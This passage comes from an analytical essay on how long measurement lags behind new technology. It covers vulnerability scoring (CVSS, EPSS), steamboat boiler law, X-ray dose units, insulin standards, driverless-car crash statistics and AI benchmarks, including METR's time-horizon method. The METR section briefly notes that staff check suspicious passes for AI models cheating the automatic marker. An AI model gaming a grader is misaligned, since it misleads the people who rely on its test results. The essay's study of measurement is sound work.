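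Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings than they had the first time. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents did better, but about 30% had never read them, so training might help. Although most participants knew that scores were inconsistent, 80% still found the system useful.

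Earlier studies had found similar problems. Wunder and colleagues describe a study of version 2 by Holm and Afridi in which 38% of ratings fell into a different severity level from the one in the US government's database. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments*, by Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, compared version 3 scores from people with different backgrounds. Computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, but even the more accurate groups' scores varied widely.

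Organisations that score flaws professionally also disagree. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the government's database of flaws and compares its answers with those of outside contributors. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Rapid7, Inc. as of 06/28/2026* (2026) covers 40 flaws, with eight questions each. Rapid7, a security company, gave the same answer as NIST to 230 of the 320 questions, or 72%, which leaves an average of more than two disagreements per flaw. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Wordfence as of 04/09/2026* (2026) shows an 82.5% match for Wordfence, which specialises in website security.

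Version 4 replaced the question about security boundaries with separate ratings for damage to the flawed system and damage to other systems. This should remove one of the worst sources of disagreement, though analysts still have to decide where one system ends and the next begins.

### Does a high score predict an attack?

Even if every analyst agreed on a score, it could still be a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. In *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, Allodi and Massacci (2014) tested this with the method that researchers used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. They compared flaws that attackers had exploited with similar flaws that attackers had not, and checked whether high scores were more common among the exploited flaws.

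"Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies" (2014) found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high severity score was no better than choosing flaws at random. Published attack code for a flaw was a better warning sign, and the best warning sign was a tool for attacking it on sale in criminal markets.

High scores can be common among attacked flaws and still be of little use for choosing which flaws to fix. Allodi (2018) cites an estimate that attackers use about 15% of published flaws. Suppose that is 150 out of 1,000, and that 90% of those 150 score highly, but so do 80% of the other 850. A team that fixes every high-scoring flaw will fix 135 of the 150 that attackers use, but it will have to fix 815 flaws in total. Only 16.6% of those will be flaws that attackers use, barely more than the 15% it would get by choosing at random.

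Koscinski and colleagues found a similar pattern in 600 flaws in Microsoft products from 2024. Attackers were known to have used 13 of them, and 12 of those scored above 7. But more than half of the 600 flaws fell into the top three score bands, so the score did little to narrow down which ones to fix first. Thirteen flaws are too few to estimate accurately how much better than chance the score performed.

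### Forecasting attacks from past attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw. The original design, described in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019), covered the twelve months after a flaw became public. EPSS now covers the next 30 days, and FIRST updates the estimates daily. The model learns from records of past attacks which features of a flaw, such as the software's maker, the flaw's age or published attack code, tend to precede an attack. According to *SecScore* (2024), the first version used 16 variables and the third used 1,477.

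Researchers can test these forecasts by waiting a month. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) tested forecasts for 1 December 2022 this way, using two measures. Coverage is the share of attacked flaws that a team would have fixed by following the forecasts, and efficiency is the share of the team's fixes that would have gone to attacked flaws.

| Version | Cut-off for fixing a flaw | Efficiency | Coverage |
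|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 43.0% | 31.1% |
| 2 | 16% | 45.5% | 44.8% |
| 3 | 36% | 78.5% | 67.8% |

If attackers had used 1,000 flaws that month, a team following version 3 would have fixed 678 of them and made 186 unnecessary fixes. Version 3 did much better than the earlier versions, and the study found that all three beat the CVSS score. However, the study covers only one month, and FIRST replaced version 3 with version 4 in March 2025.

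Koscinski and colleagues judged EPSS much less favorably. They checked its estimates for the 1,226 flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had listed as known to be used by attackers. Only 19.9% had ever received an EPSS probability of 50% or more before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had received no estimate.

This test is harsher than it looks. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 flaws a 10% chance of being attacked and attackers use 100 of them, the forecast rate is exactly right, yet all 100 attacked flaws had "low" probabilities. CISA also added most of the entries on its list before version 3 existed, and attackers often use a flaw before it has a public entry to score. But part of the gap is probably real. The favourable test counted every flaw attacked that month, including old ones under constant attack, which are easy to forecast. Security teams most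 need warning of the first attack, and Koscinski and colleagues' results suggest that EPSS is much weaker at predicting it.

Spring and other critics of CVSS took a third approach and replaced the number with a decision tree. Users of their system, SSVC, answer questions about whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack and how much the affected system matters. Their answers lead to a recommendation for how urgently to act. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) notes that teams could interpret the questions in SSVC's first version differently.

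Koscinski and colleagues compared these systems and one other on the 600 Microsoft flaws and found almost no agreement beyond chance. Only five flaws made the top 100 in all four. Some disagreement is expected, since severity and likelihood are different, but it means a team's priorities depend heavily on which system it uses.

### Rules that depend on the score

Regulators and industry bodies adopted CVSS without waiting for this evidence. By 2010, companies that accepted payment cards had to pass regular scans of their internet-facing systems, and they normally failed if a scan found a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. Card companies enforce this rule by contract. In 2016 the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, issued CVSS 3.0 as an international recommendation.

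In April 2019 CISA issued a legally binding order requiring US government agencies to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems within 15 days and high-severity ones within 30, based on CVSS ratings. Analysts often disagree about whether exploiting a flaw requires action by a user. In CVSS version 3.1, that answer alone can move a flaw from 9.8 (critical) to 8.8 (high), which doubles the deadline.

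A second order, in November 2021, relied on evidence of attacks instead. It created CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used and generally gave agencies two weeks to fix new entries. This avoids having to predict which flaws attackers will use, but CISA can list a flaw only after someone has used it. An executive order signed on 2 June 2026 still relies partly on CISA's power to make agencies patch their systems, according to AEI's *Can cybersecurity policy keep up with AI*.

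Other laws reward precautions without measuring security. *NISTs Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes an Ohio law that favours businesses with appropriate controls, such as those in NIST's cybersecurity framework.

Rules based on a score also need someone to produce it. For years, much of the world relied on analysts at NIST's National Vulnerability Database to score new entries on the CVE list. In February 2024 NIST sharply cut back this work, and thousands of flaws accumulated without its analysis. It hired a contractor and returned to roughly its old pace, but submissions had risen by 32% in 2024, and in March 2025 NIST said the backlog was still growing. The next month it gave low priority to flaws published before 2018. In mid-2026 it was still checking scores from outside contributors against its own. If the database relies more on those contributors, their disagreements with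 NIST will matter more.

### When the attacker can see the score

Attackers can read the same scores and deadlines as defenders. If every company fixes flaws above 7 first, a flaw that scores 6 becomes more attractive to attackers because it will stay open longer. Attackers can also combine several flaws that each look minor. A score that was accurate when researchers tested it could become less accurate because people act on it.

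Attackers deliberately look for whatever a test has missed, and the successful ones may never appear in the data. EPSS forecasts are based only on attacks that someone detected. Drug-resistant tuberculosis and the diesel cars that met emissions limits only in the laboratory are partial parallels, but bacteria don't evolve resistance on purpose, and road tests could catch the cars.

Forecasts also affect the events they predict. If EPSS gives a flaw a 90% chance of attack and everyone fixes it that week, attackers may move on, and the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful. Someone could also try to manipulate the forecasts by planting fake attack code or social media posts. *SecScore* lists the integrity of the input data among the unresolved concerns about EPSS.

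But attackers may adapt more slowly than this suggests. Allodi describes research in which attackers kept using the same attack for two or three years before replacing it on a large scale. He also cites a study of 20 flaws that attackers had used before the software's makers knew about them. Two accounted for millions of attacks, and most of the others for a few dozen. Attackers have limited time too, and reusing an old method that still works saves time. This is probably why a model fitted to last year's attacks can forecast next month's. Such a model may work less well if attackers start switching methods faster, which is a reasonable worry now that AI models can break into simulated company networks.

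In 2009 Vilhelm Verendel reviewed work on measuring security from 1981 to 2008 and called quantified security a "weak hypothesis". Researchers had borrowed methods from economics and reliability engineering, but had rarely tested them against real attacks or compared them with one another. That criticism no longer applies to predicting which known flaws attackers will use soon, because researchers have tested the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) against real attacks and compared it with other methods. This is only one narrow question in security measurement.

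It still applies to the question most buyers and regulators care about, which is how secure a whole product or organisation is. Fixing the right known flaws does not protect against unknown ones, stolen passwords or dishonest employees. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said on Microsoft's podcast in 2025 that measures of what works are "very, very hard to come by". Company boards ask how much harm a new defence will prevent, and security chiefs struggle to answer. According to Microsoft's summary of its case studies, security tests often inform decisions about risk instead of triggering enforcement, which seems sensible for measurements this uncertain.

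### Dating the milestones

We date two measurements here: how severe a known flaw is and how likely attackers are to use it. The table counts from 1995, when the internet was opening up to businesses and the public.

| Milestone | Severity (CVSS) | Likelihood of attack (EPSS) |
|---|---|---|
| First agreed measure | 2005 (10 years) | 2019 (24 years) |
| Reproducible standard method | Not reached | 2021 (26 years) |
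| Binding use by a regulator | 2019 (24 years) | Not reached |
| Proof that the measure predicts outcomes | Not reached | 2023 (28 years) |

Neither measurement has met every milestone, so this is another censored case, with a lag of at least 31 years by 2026. The EPSS dates are generous. Anyone has been able to look up the same published scores since 2021, but outsiders can't recalculate them because FIRST does not release the underlying data or model. The 2023 proof relies on a favourable test that later work partly contradicts.

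The lag is 24 years or less if it ends at the first binding federal use of CVSS, because earlier US patching orders date from 2015. If security grades of any kind count, the lag is negative, because the Orange Book became a Defense Department standard in 1985, ten years before the starting date. However, its grades never showed how often attackers would succeed.

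## Steam boilers, X-rays, insulin and driverless cars: slower and faster cases

Steam boilers, X-rays, insulin and driverless cars show how widely the lag can vary. Insulin took about two years and X-rays about sixty. These cases are not a random sample, so averaging them would not produce a sensible forecast.

### Boilers that burst before anyone knew why

James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Watt opposed higher pressures because they made explosions more likely. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines, which first spread widely on steamboats. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

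Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-version software experiment with John Knight, tells this history in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992), reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). She argues that people were using the engines before the science was well understood. Engineers quickly learned how steam behaved in the cylinder and how strong the engine's materials were, but they knew much less about how pressure built up in the boiler, how corrosion weakened it or why it burst. They added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. The designers had also assumed that operators would be careful, but many crews had little training and could get more work done by overriding the safety devices.

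In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people. The federal government then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate. Between 1831 and 1836 its researchers ran experiments on boilers and blew some up in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. They also found that the more water they pumped into an overheated boiler, the further the pressure fell, contrary to the common belief that adding water produced a burst of high-pressure steam.

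The Franklin Institute published the first part of its report in 1836, but few people who worked on the rivers read it. Only 500 copies were printed separately. A government report with long extracts came out in 1849, in 10,000 copies.

Congress acted before the findings had spread. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and in July Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* on steam vessels. An inspector had to examine each boiler every six months and certify whether, in his opinion, it was "sound and fit for use". The boat's owner paid the inspector's five-dollar fee. The Act did not specify how to test a boiler, and five years later Congress was still asking experts whether water pressure or some other method was best.

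Congress answered that question with a second law, passed in August 1852. Once a year, an inspector had to fill each high-pressure boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the maximum allowed in service. The law also described a reference boiler, 42 inches across and made of good quarter-inch iron plate. When new, it could work at up to 110 pounds per square inch, after a test at 165. Inspectors rated other boilers by comparing their strength with that of the reference boiler. For the same plate, a cylinder's strength is inversely proportional to its diameter, so a 63-inch boiler would be limited to about 73 pounds.

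The water test couldn't show whether a crew would let the boiler run dry, so the law also required gauges and a reliable water supply. Inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach.

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, checked whether the laws worked on the western rivers. They divided the number of explosions by the miles that passengers and crew travelled. Averaging their yearly figures gives these rates:

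| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|
| 1825 to 1829 | 44 |
| 1847 to 1851 | 9 |
| 1853 to 1860 | 2 |

They found no effect from the 1838 law. Their main model, which allows for the long-term trend, the age of the boats and crowding, implies that explosions were about 65% less frequent after the 1852 law than they would have been without it.

That is good evidence that the second law helped, but not all of the improvement can be attributed to the water test. The same law also let inspectors license engineers, and in the years just before it passed, many boats had fitted pumps that kept water flowing to the boiler at the dock, where most explosions happened. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federally funded research may have done more for safety than regulation did, but this is a guess, because their model does not measure the effect of research.

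Their figures also count against Leveson's stronger claim in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that when inventions get ahead of science, risk always increases until science catches up. Explosions on these rivers rose from about 4 in 1825 to 10 in 1851, but travel grew 36-fold. The risk per mile fell by about four-fifths before national law required a test, probably because boatbuilders and mechanics were learning by trial and error.

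The 1852 law did not cover boilers on land. Britain enforced high standards in the late nineteenth century, and in 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people there, compared with 383 in the United States, which had about twice the population. In March 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. No state had a legal boiler code in the nineteenth century, according to *140 Years and Counting*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Massachusetts published its rules in 1908, and ASME published its first boiler code in 1915. American factories therefore got a national code 63 years after passenger steamboats got a compulsory test, even though the same test would have worked on land.

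### X-rays and the wrong safe dose

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895. Within three months, an experimenter trying to detect a coin through someone's head had given him a bald patch. Many users had burns on their hands within a year. As Doll (1995) recounts in *Hazards of ionising radiation*, some experts blamed these injuries on electric charges, ozone or particles of platinum from the tube. Experiments on rats convinced them in 1900 that the rays were responsible.

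Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues (2015), in *Early X-ray workers*, estimate that 10% to 25% of people who began using X-rays in 1896 would eventually die from radiation, compared with 1% to 2% of those who began in the following decade. As with steamboats, most of this improvement came before anyone could measure X-rays well, as operators learned to keep out of the beam and shield themselves.

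Doctors at first judged the X-ray dose by its effect on skin. One definition of a unit was the dose that faintly reddened the skin of about four in five patients within 10 to 20 days. Another relied on hair falling out after three weeks. The result depended on the patient's complexion, the doctor's eye for colour and how long the doctor waited to look. The European Environment Agency notes that the lack of an agreed unit made it hard to set effective protection standards.

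X-rays could be measured better by the electric charge they produce when they knock electrons off air molecules. An instrument called an ionisation chamber measures this charge. *The skin dose of pelvic radiographs since 1896* reports that Germany introduced a unit of this kind in 1924, and other countries adopted a nearly identical one, the roentgen, in 1928. The German unit was 6.5% larger, but this hardly mattered because anyone could convert between the two, which had not been possible with different doctors' ideas of faint reddening.

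Safety committees could now set numerical limits on exposure. According to the National Academies' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine*, an international committee set a limit of 0.2 roentgens a day for workers in 1934, and its American counterpart halved it two years later. Both limits were recommendations from voluntary bodies.

The unit was sound, but the committees were using it to prevent the wrong harm, visible tissue damage. Doll writes that specialists generally believed that avoiding this damage would also avoid cancer. But visible damage was an unreliable surrogate for cancer, because doses too small to damage tissue visibly could still cause cancer many years later.

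The first strong statistical warning came in 1944, when a researcher named March compared the deaths of American radiologists with those of other doctors. Leukaemia accounted for 4.57% of 173 deaths among radiologists and 0.44% of more than 50,000 deaths among the other doctors. Eight radiologists had died of it, when fewer than one would have been expected to at the other doctors' rate. Even March was cautious about blaming radiation, although animal experiments had already shown that it could cause leukaemia.

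British and American committees reported in 1956 that they still could not quantify the risks of small doses of radiation. Two large studies changed this. One followed about 120,000 people who lived in Hiroshima or Nagasaki in 1950, and researchers estimated the dose each survivor had received from the atomic bombs. The other covered 14,000 British patients treated with X-rays for a disease of the spine, and in 1957 it related their doses to their risk of leukaemia. As evidence accumulated, authorities repeatedly lowered the permitted doses.

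### How one batch of insulin made laboratories agree

In January 1922 doctors in Toronto injected insulin, a hormone that lowers blood sugar, into a 14-year-old boy dying of diabetes. Makers extracted it from animal pancreases, and batches varied widely in strength. A weak batch left the patient untreated, while an unexpectedly strong one could cause convulsions or death within hours.

Chemists could not yet measure insulin directly, so researchers tested each batch on animals. They injected fasting rabbits and measured how far their blood sugar fell, or injected groups of mice and counted how many had convulsions. In 1923 a League of Nations conference in Edinburgh agreed on a unit based on the response of a two-kilogram rabbit. But rabbits differ in breed, diet and sensitivity, so two careful laboratories could still assign different strengths to the same batch.

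The solution was a reference preparation, a stable supply of dried insulin that every laboratory could use for comparison. In 1925 the League's experts adopted one and defined it as containing eight units per milligram.

Suppose one laboratory finds that 0.2 milligrams of the reference lowers its rabbits' blood sugar as much as 0.4 milligrams of a new batch. A second laboratory has less sensitive rabbits and needs 0.3 and 0.6 milligrams for the same effect. If each laboratory tested only the new batch, the second would rate it a third weaker than the first would. When they compare it with the reference, both find it half as strong, because the rabbits' sensitivity affects both injections equally. Both therefore label it four units per milligram.

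This works only if the new batch and the reference contain the same active substance. A different drug might be half as strong as insulin in rabbits but equally strong in people.

Insulin was unusually easy to measure. Researchers had only one substance to test, its effect appeared within hours, and animals were cheap enough for them to repeat the test many times. The target also stayed the same, because the hormone they extracted in 1925 was no different from the one they extracted in 1922. Doctors could quickly check whether the units corresponded to an effect in patients by measuring their blood sugar after a dose.

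### How many miles would prove a driverless car safe?

Driverless cars are much harder to measure because the worst outcome is so rare. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far such cars would have to travel to prove themselves. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, showing that driverless cars were no worse would take

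3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years without a death to show that its death rate was no worse than that of human drivers. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries were some 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate was no worse.

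A larger fleet shortens the wait. Cars covering 2 million miles a week would reach 275 million miles in under three years, but 8.8 billion miles would still take 85 years. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and its cars have driven enough miles to allow useful comparisons for injuries.

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a study in 2025 covering 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas and counted crashes regardless of who was at fault.

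| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Collisions between vehicles at intersections, with any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Collisions between vehicles at intersections, with an airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |

The interval for serious injuries is wide because there were so few of them, but even at its lower end, Waymo's cars had substantially fewer of these crashes than human drivers. Waymo later reported a reduction of about 90% in serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles up to September 2025.

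The choice of comparison group is open to dispute. Human drivers don't report many minor crashes to the police, while Waymo must report its own in detail, so the researchers had to estimate the number of unreported ones. The human group also includes drunk drivers, speeding drivers and many people in old cars. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car should probably expect a smaller difference than the table shows.

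A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addressed this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models with modern safety features. Old cars are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap, but the comparison doesn't account for drunk drivers. Both studies also depended on Waymo's involvement.

Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. At the national rate RAND used, human drivers would be involved in about 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles, and they would have about a one-in-four chance of driving that far without any. Even a record with no deaths would therefore have been weak evidence. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but serious injuries are a surrogate, and a rare software fault could cause deadly crashes without adding much to the injury total. Waymo also keeps changing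 its software, so some of the miles were driven by versions it no longer uses.

### Dating the milestones

The table gives dates for the pressure test for steamboat boilers and for the measurement of radiation dose, insulin strength and the crash rate of driverless taxis. The years in brackets are counted from when each technology came into wide use.

| Milestone | Boilers | X-rays | Insulin | Driverless taxis |
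|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide use | 1816 | 1896 | 1923 | 2020 |
| First agreed measure | 1852 (36) | 1928 (32) | 1923 (0) | 2016 (before wide use) |
| Reproducible standard method | 1852 (36) | 1928 (32) | 1925 (2) | Not reached |
| Binding use by a regulator | 1852 (36) | 1957 (61) | 1925 (2) | Not reached |
| Proof that the measure predicts outcomes | 1860 (44) | 1957 (61) | 1923 (0) | Not reached for deaths |

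The lag is about 44 years for steamboat boilers, 61 for X-rays and 2 for insulin. For driverless taxis, it had not ended by 2026 and was already at least six years. Measuring the boiler lag from the first high-pressure engines would add about 16 years, and ending it with the ASME code would make it 99 years.

Some dates depend on the country. In 1925 Britain passed a law controlling the strength of insulin, but the United States did not require government testing of every batch until 1941. Using the US date would make the lag 18 years. The 1957 date for binding X-ray limits comes from the US Atomic Energy Commission's rules, which applied to nuclear materials and left regulation of most X-ray machines to the states.

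How quickly measurement matures seems to depend most on the delay before harm appears. An overdose of insulin shows within hours, while a cancer caused by radiation may take decades. Frequent harms are also easier to measure, which is why Waymo can say much more about injuries than about deaths. It also helps if the thing being tested stays the same. Tests of one batch of insulin remain relevant to the next, but tests of old driving software may not apply to a new version. Boilers on land are an exception, because a workable test existed but no law required it.

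Four hand-picked cases can't prove this explanation, but insulin allows a comparison within a single technology. Researchers needed about two years to standardise its strength, which they could check against a patient's blood sugar the same day. It took much longer to find out whether keeping blood sugar close to normal would protect patients from eye and kidney damage, because the damage takes years to develop. A large American trial settled the question in 1993, seventy years after insulin went on general sale.

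## Measuring what AI models can do: benchmarks and the time horizon

Testing what an AI model can do has some of the advantages that made insulin quick to measure. A model often answers within minutes, testers can run it thousands of times, and a computer can mark many of the answers. But unlike insulin, AI models keep changing, because companies replace their best ones every few months.

Researchers mostly measure these abilities with benchmarks, and the results have changed the direction of the whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts that in 1987 the best AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods on a speech-to-text benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Interest and funding then largely disappeared for 25 years. In 2012 a neural network easily beat other programs on ImageNet, a benchmark for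 classifying pictures, and the deep learning boom began.

### Benchmarks that wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. Suppose one model would get 98% of all possible questions right and another 99%, so the second makes half as many mistakes. On a test of 100 questions, the weaker model will score at least as high as the stronger one about four times in ten.

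FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, reached this point quickly. When its hardest level, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved before, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

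SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful for other reasons. The benchmark tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, which raises scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. Readers couldn't tell from the scores which error was larger.

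Researchers can replace a benchmark that has become too easy with a harder one, but they can't tell from the scores alone whether a model that gets 60% on the new test is better than one that got 90% on the old test. To compare the two models, they need a scale that applies across tests.

### How to read a model's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, proposed such a scale in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. A two-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself is often several times faster.

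According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures how long tasks take people by paying professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, to attempt them. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in the version METR used from January 2026 had no usable times, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

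Next, the model attempts the same tasks, typically six to eight times each, using software that lets it write and run code. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure, and staff check suspicious passes for cheating.

METR then fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β],

where *h* is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50% whatever the value of β.

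Suppose a model produces these results:

| Time the task takes a person | Attempts that succeed | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 8 hours | 20% | 1 to 4 |

Whenever the length quadruples, the odds fall to a quarter, so β is 1 and *h* is two hours. The curve also predicts the chance of success for untested lengths, such as 33% on a four-hour task. Real results don't fall exactly on a curve, so METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

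The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. The model above has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes and a 99% horizon of 73 seconds, so an employer who can tolerate few mistakes would learn little from the two-hour figure.

The even chance is also an average across many tasks, and a model's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

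### Wide error bars and a steadier trend

Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main authors at METR said they had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and attempts from its results and fitting the curve again to each sample. The interval is wide largely because the result depends on which tasks are in the test.

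Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, or from less than one working day to more than eight. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally but concluded that progress had been much faster than expected.

The intervals grow because the best models are near the end of the test. Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at two-hour tasks, the longest tasks take 16 hours, and the tester fits a curve through those two lengths alone:

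| Success on 16-hour tasks | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 60% | 38 hours |
| 70% | 420 hours |

If the test contains ten 16-hour tasks, solving two more of them raises the estimate from two working days to more than ten working weeks. METR's estimates are less erratic because they use tasks of many lengths, but they have the same weakness. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

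The human times are uncertain too. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. People had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks that METR estimated at eight hours or more. Some of the longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than METR's figures, which would make the best models seem more capable than they are. Correcting for this might lower their horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

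The estimates also depend on which tasks and human attempts METR counts. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out reduces the Opus 4.6 estimate from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, so practice may not explain the drop. The drop came almost entirely from a few optimisation tasks, a type of work the model was good at anyway. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting those attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

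The growth rate is much more robust. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10%. If every task is really half as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon halves, but the ratios between them stay the same. An error that grew with task length would distort the trend. This could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for it.

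Time horizons are thus better suited to forecasting than to regulation. A forecaster can work with a reliable growth rate, but a regulator might have to decide whether one model exceeded a limit of, say, ten hours, and the uncertainty interval for that model's time horizon would often extend both above and below the limit.

Regulators usually want to know about high reliability too, but the method has too few tasks to measure it. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, essentially the number that the zero-failure rule gives for a 1% failure rate. If each band covered a doubling in length, ten bands would run from one minute to 17 hours and need 3,000 tasks, about 13 times as many as the January version had. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be allowed to be faulty, because if 2% were impossible to solve, even a perfect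 model would score only 98%.

### Longer tasks and harder marking in November 2026

METR responded to saturation with a harder test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that publicly available models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. The paper estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and at that rate horizons would grow tenfold in a year.

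Comparing the 27 hours with earlier figures is risky, because changing the tasks changes the scale. When METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Unlike the German and international X-ray units, the old and new horizons can't be converted into each other, because no single factor can make one model's horizon shorter and another's longer.

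The full title of the November update adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Cost is probably one reason. If four people each spend 27 hours on a task, METR has to pay for 108 hours of skilled work, and some of the four may fail. Human performance is also becoming a less useful comparison, because the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

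The models' clearest remaining weaknesses are in work that a program can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments and that METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations to be useful. Companies can train a model on coding problems by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, but rewarding a good choice of research direction is harder. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative tests. But these tests require human judges, and the security analysts who scored the same flaws differently show how much trained judges can disagree.

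### Borrowing from psychology

Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams and still need comparable marks. Psychologists developed item response theory for this. It uses all the answers together to estimate how able each person is and how difficult each question is. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a person with ability *a* answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability

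*p* = 1 / [1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)].

Someone with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1, a 50% chance at difficulty 2, and a 12% chance at difficulty 4. If two exams share some questions or test-takers, a statistician can put everyone who took either exam on the same scale.

METR's curve is a version of this that uses the time people take to do a task (on a logarithmic scale) in place of its difficulty. To check this substitution, Nguyen and Fithian used results from 26 models to estimate how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for AI, then compared those estimates with the time people took.

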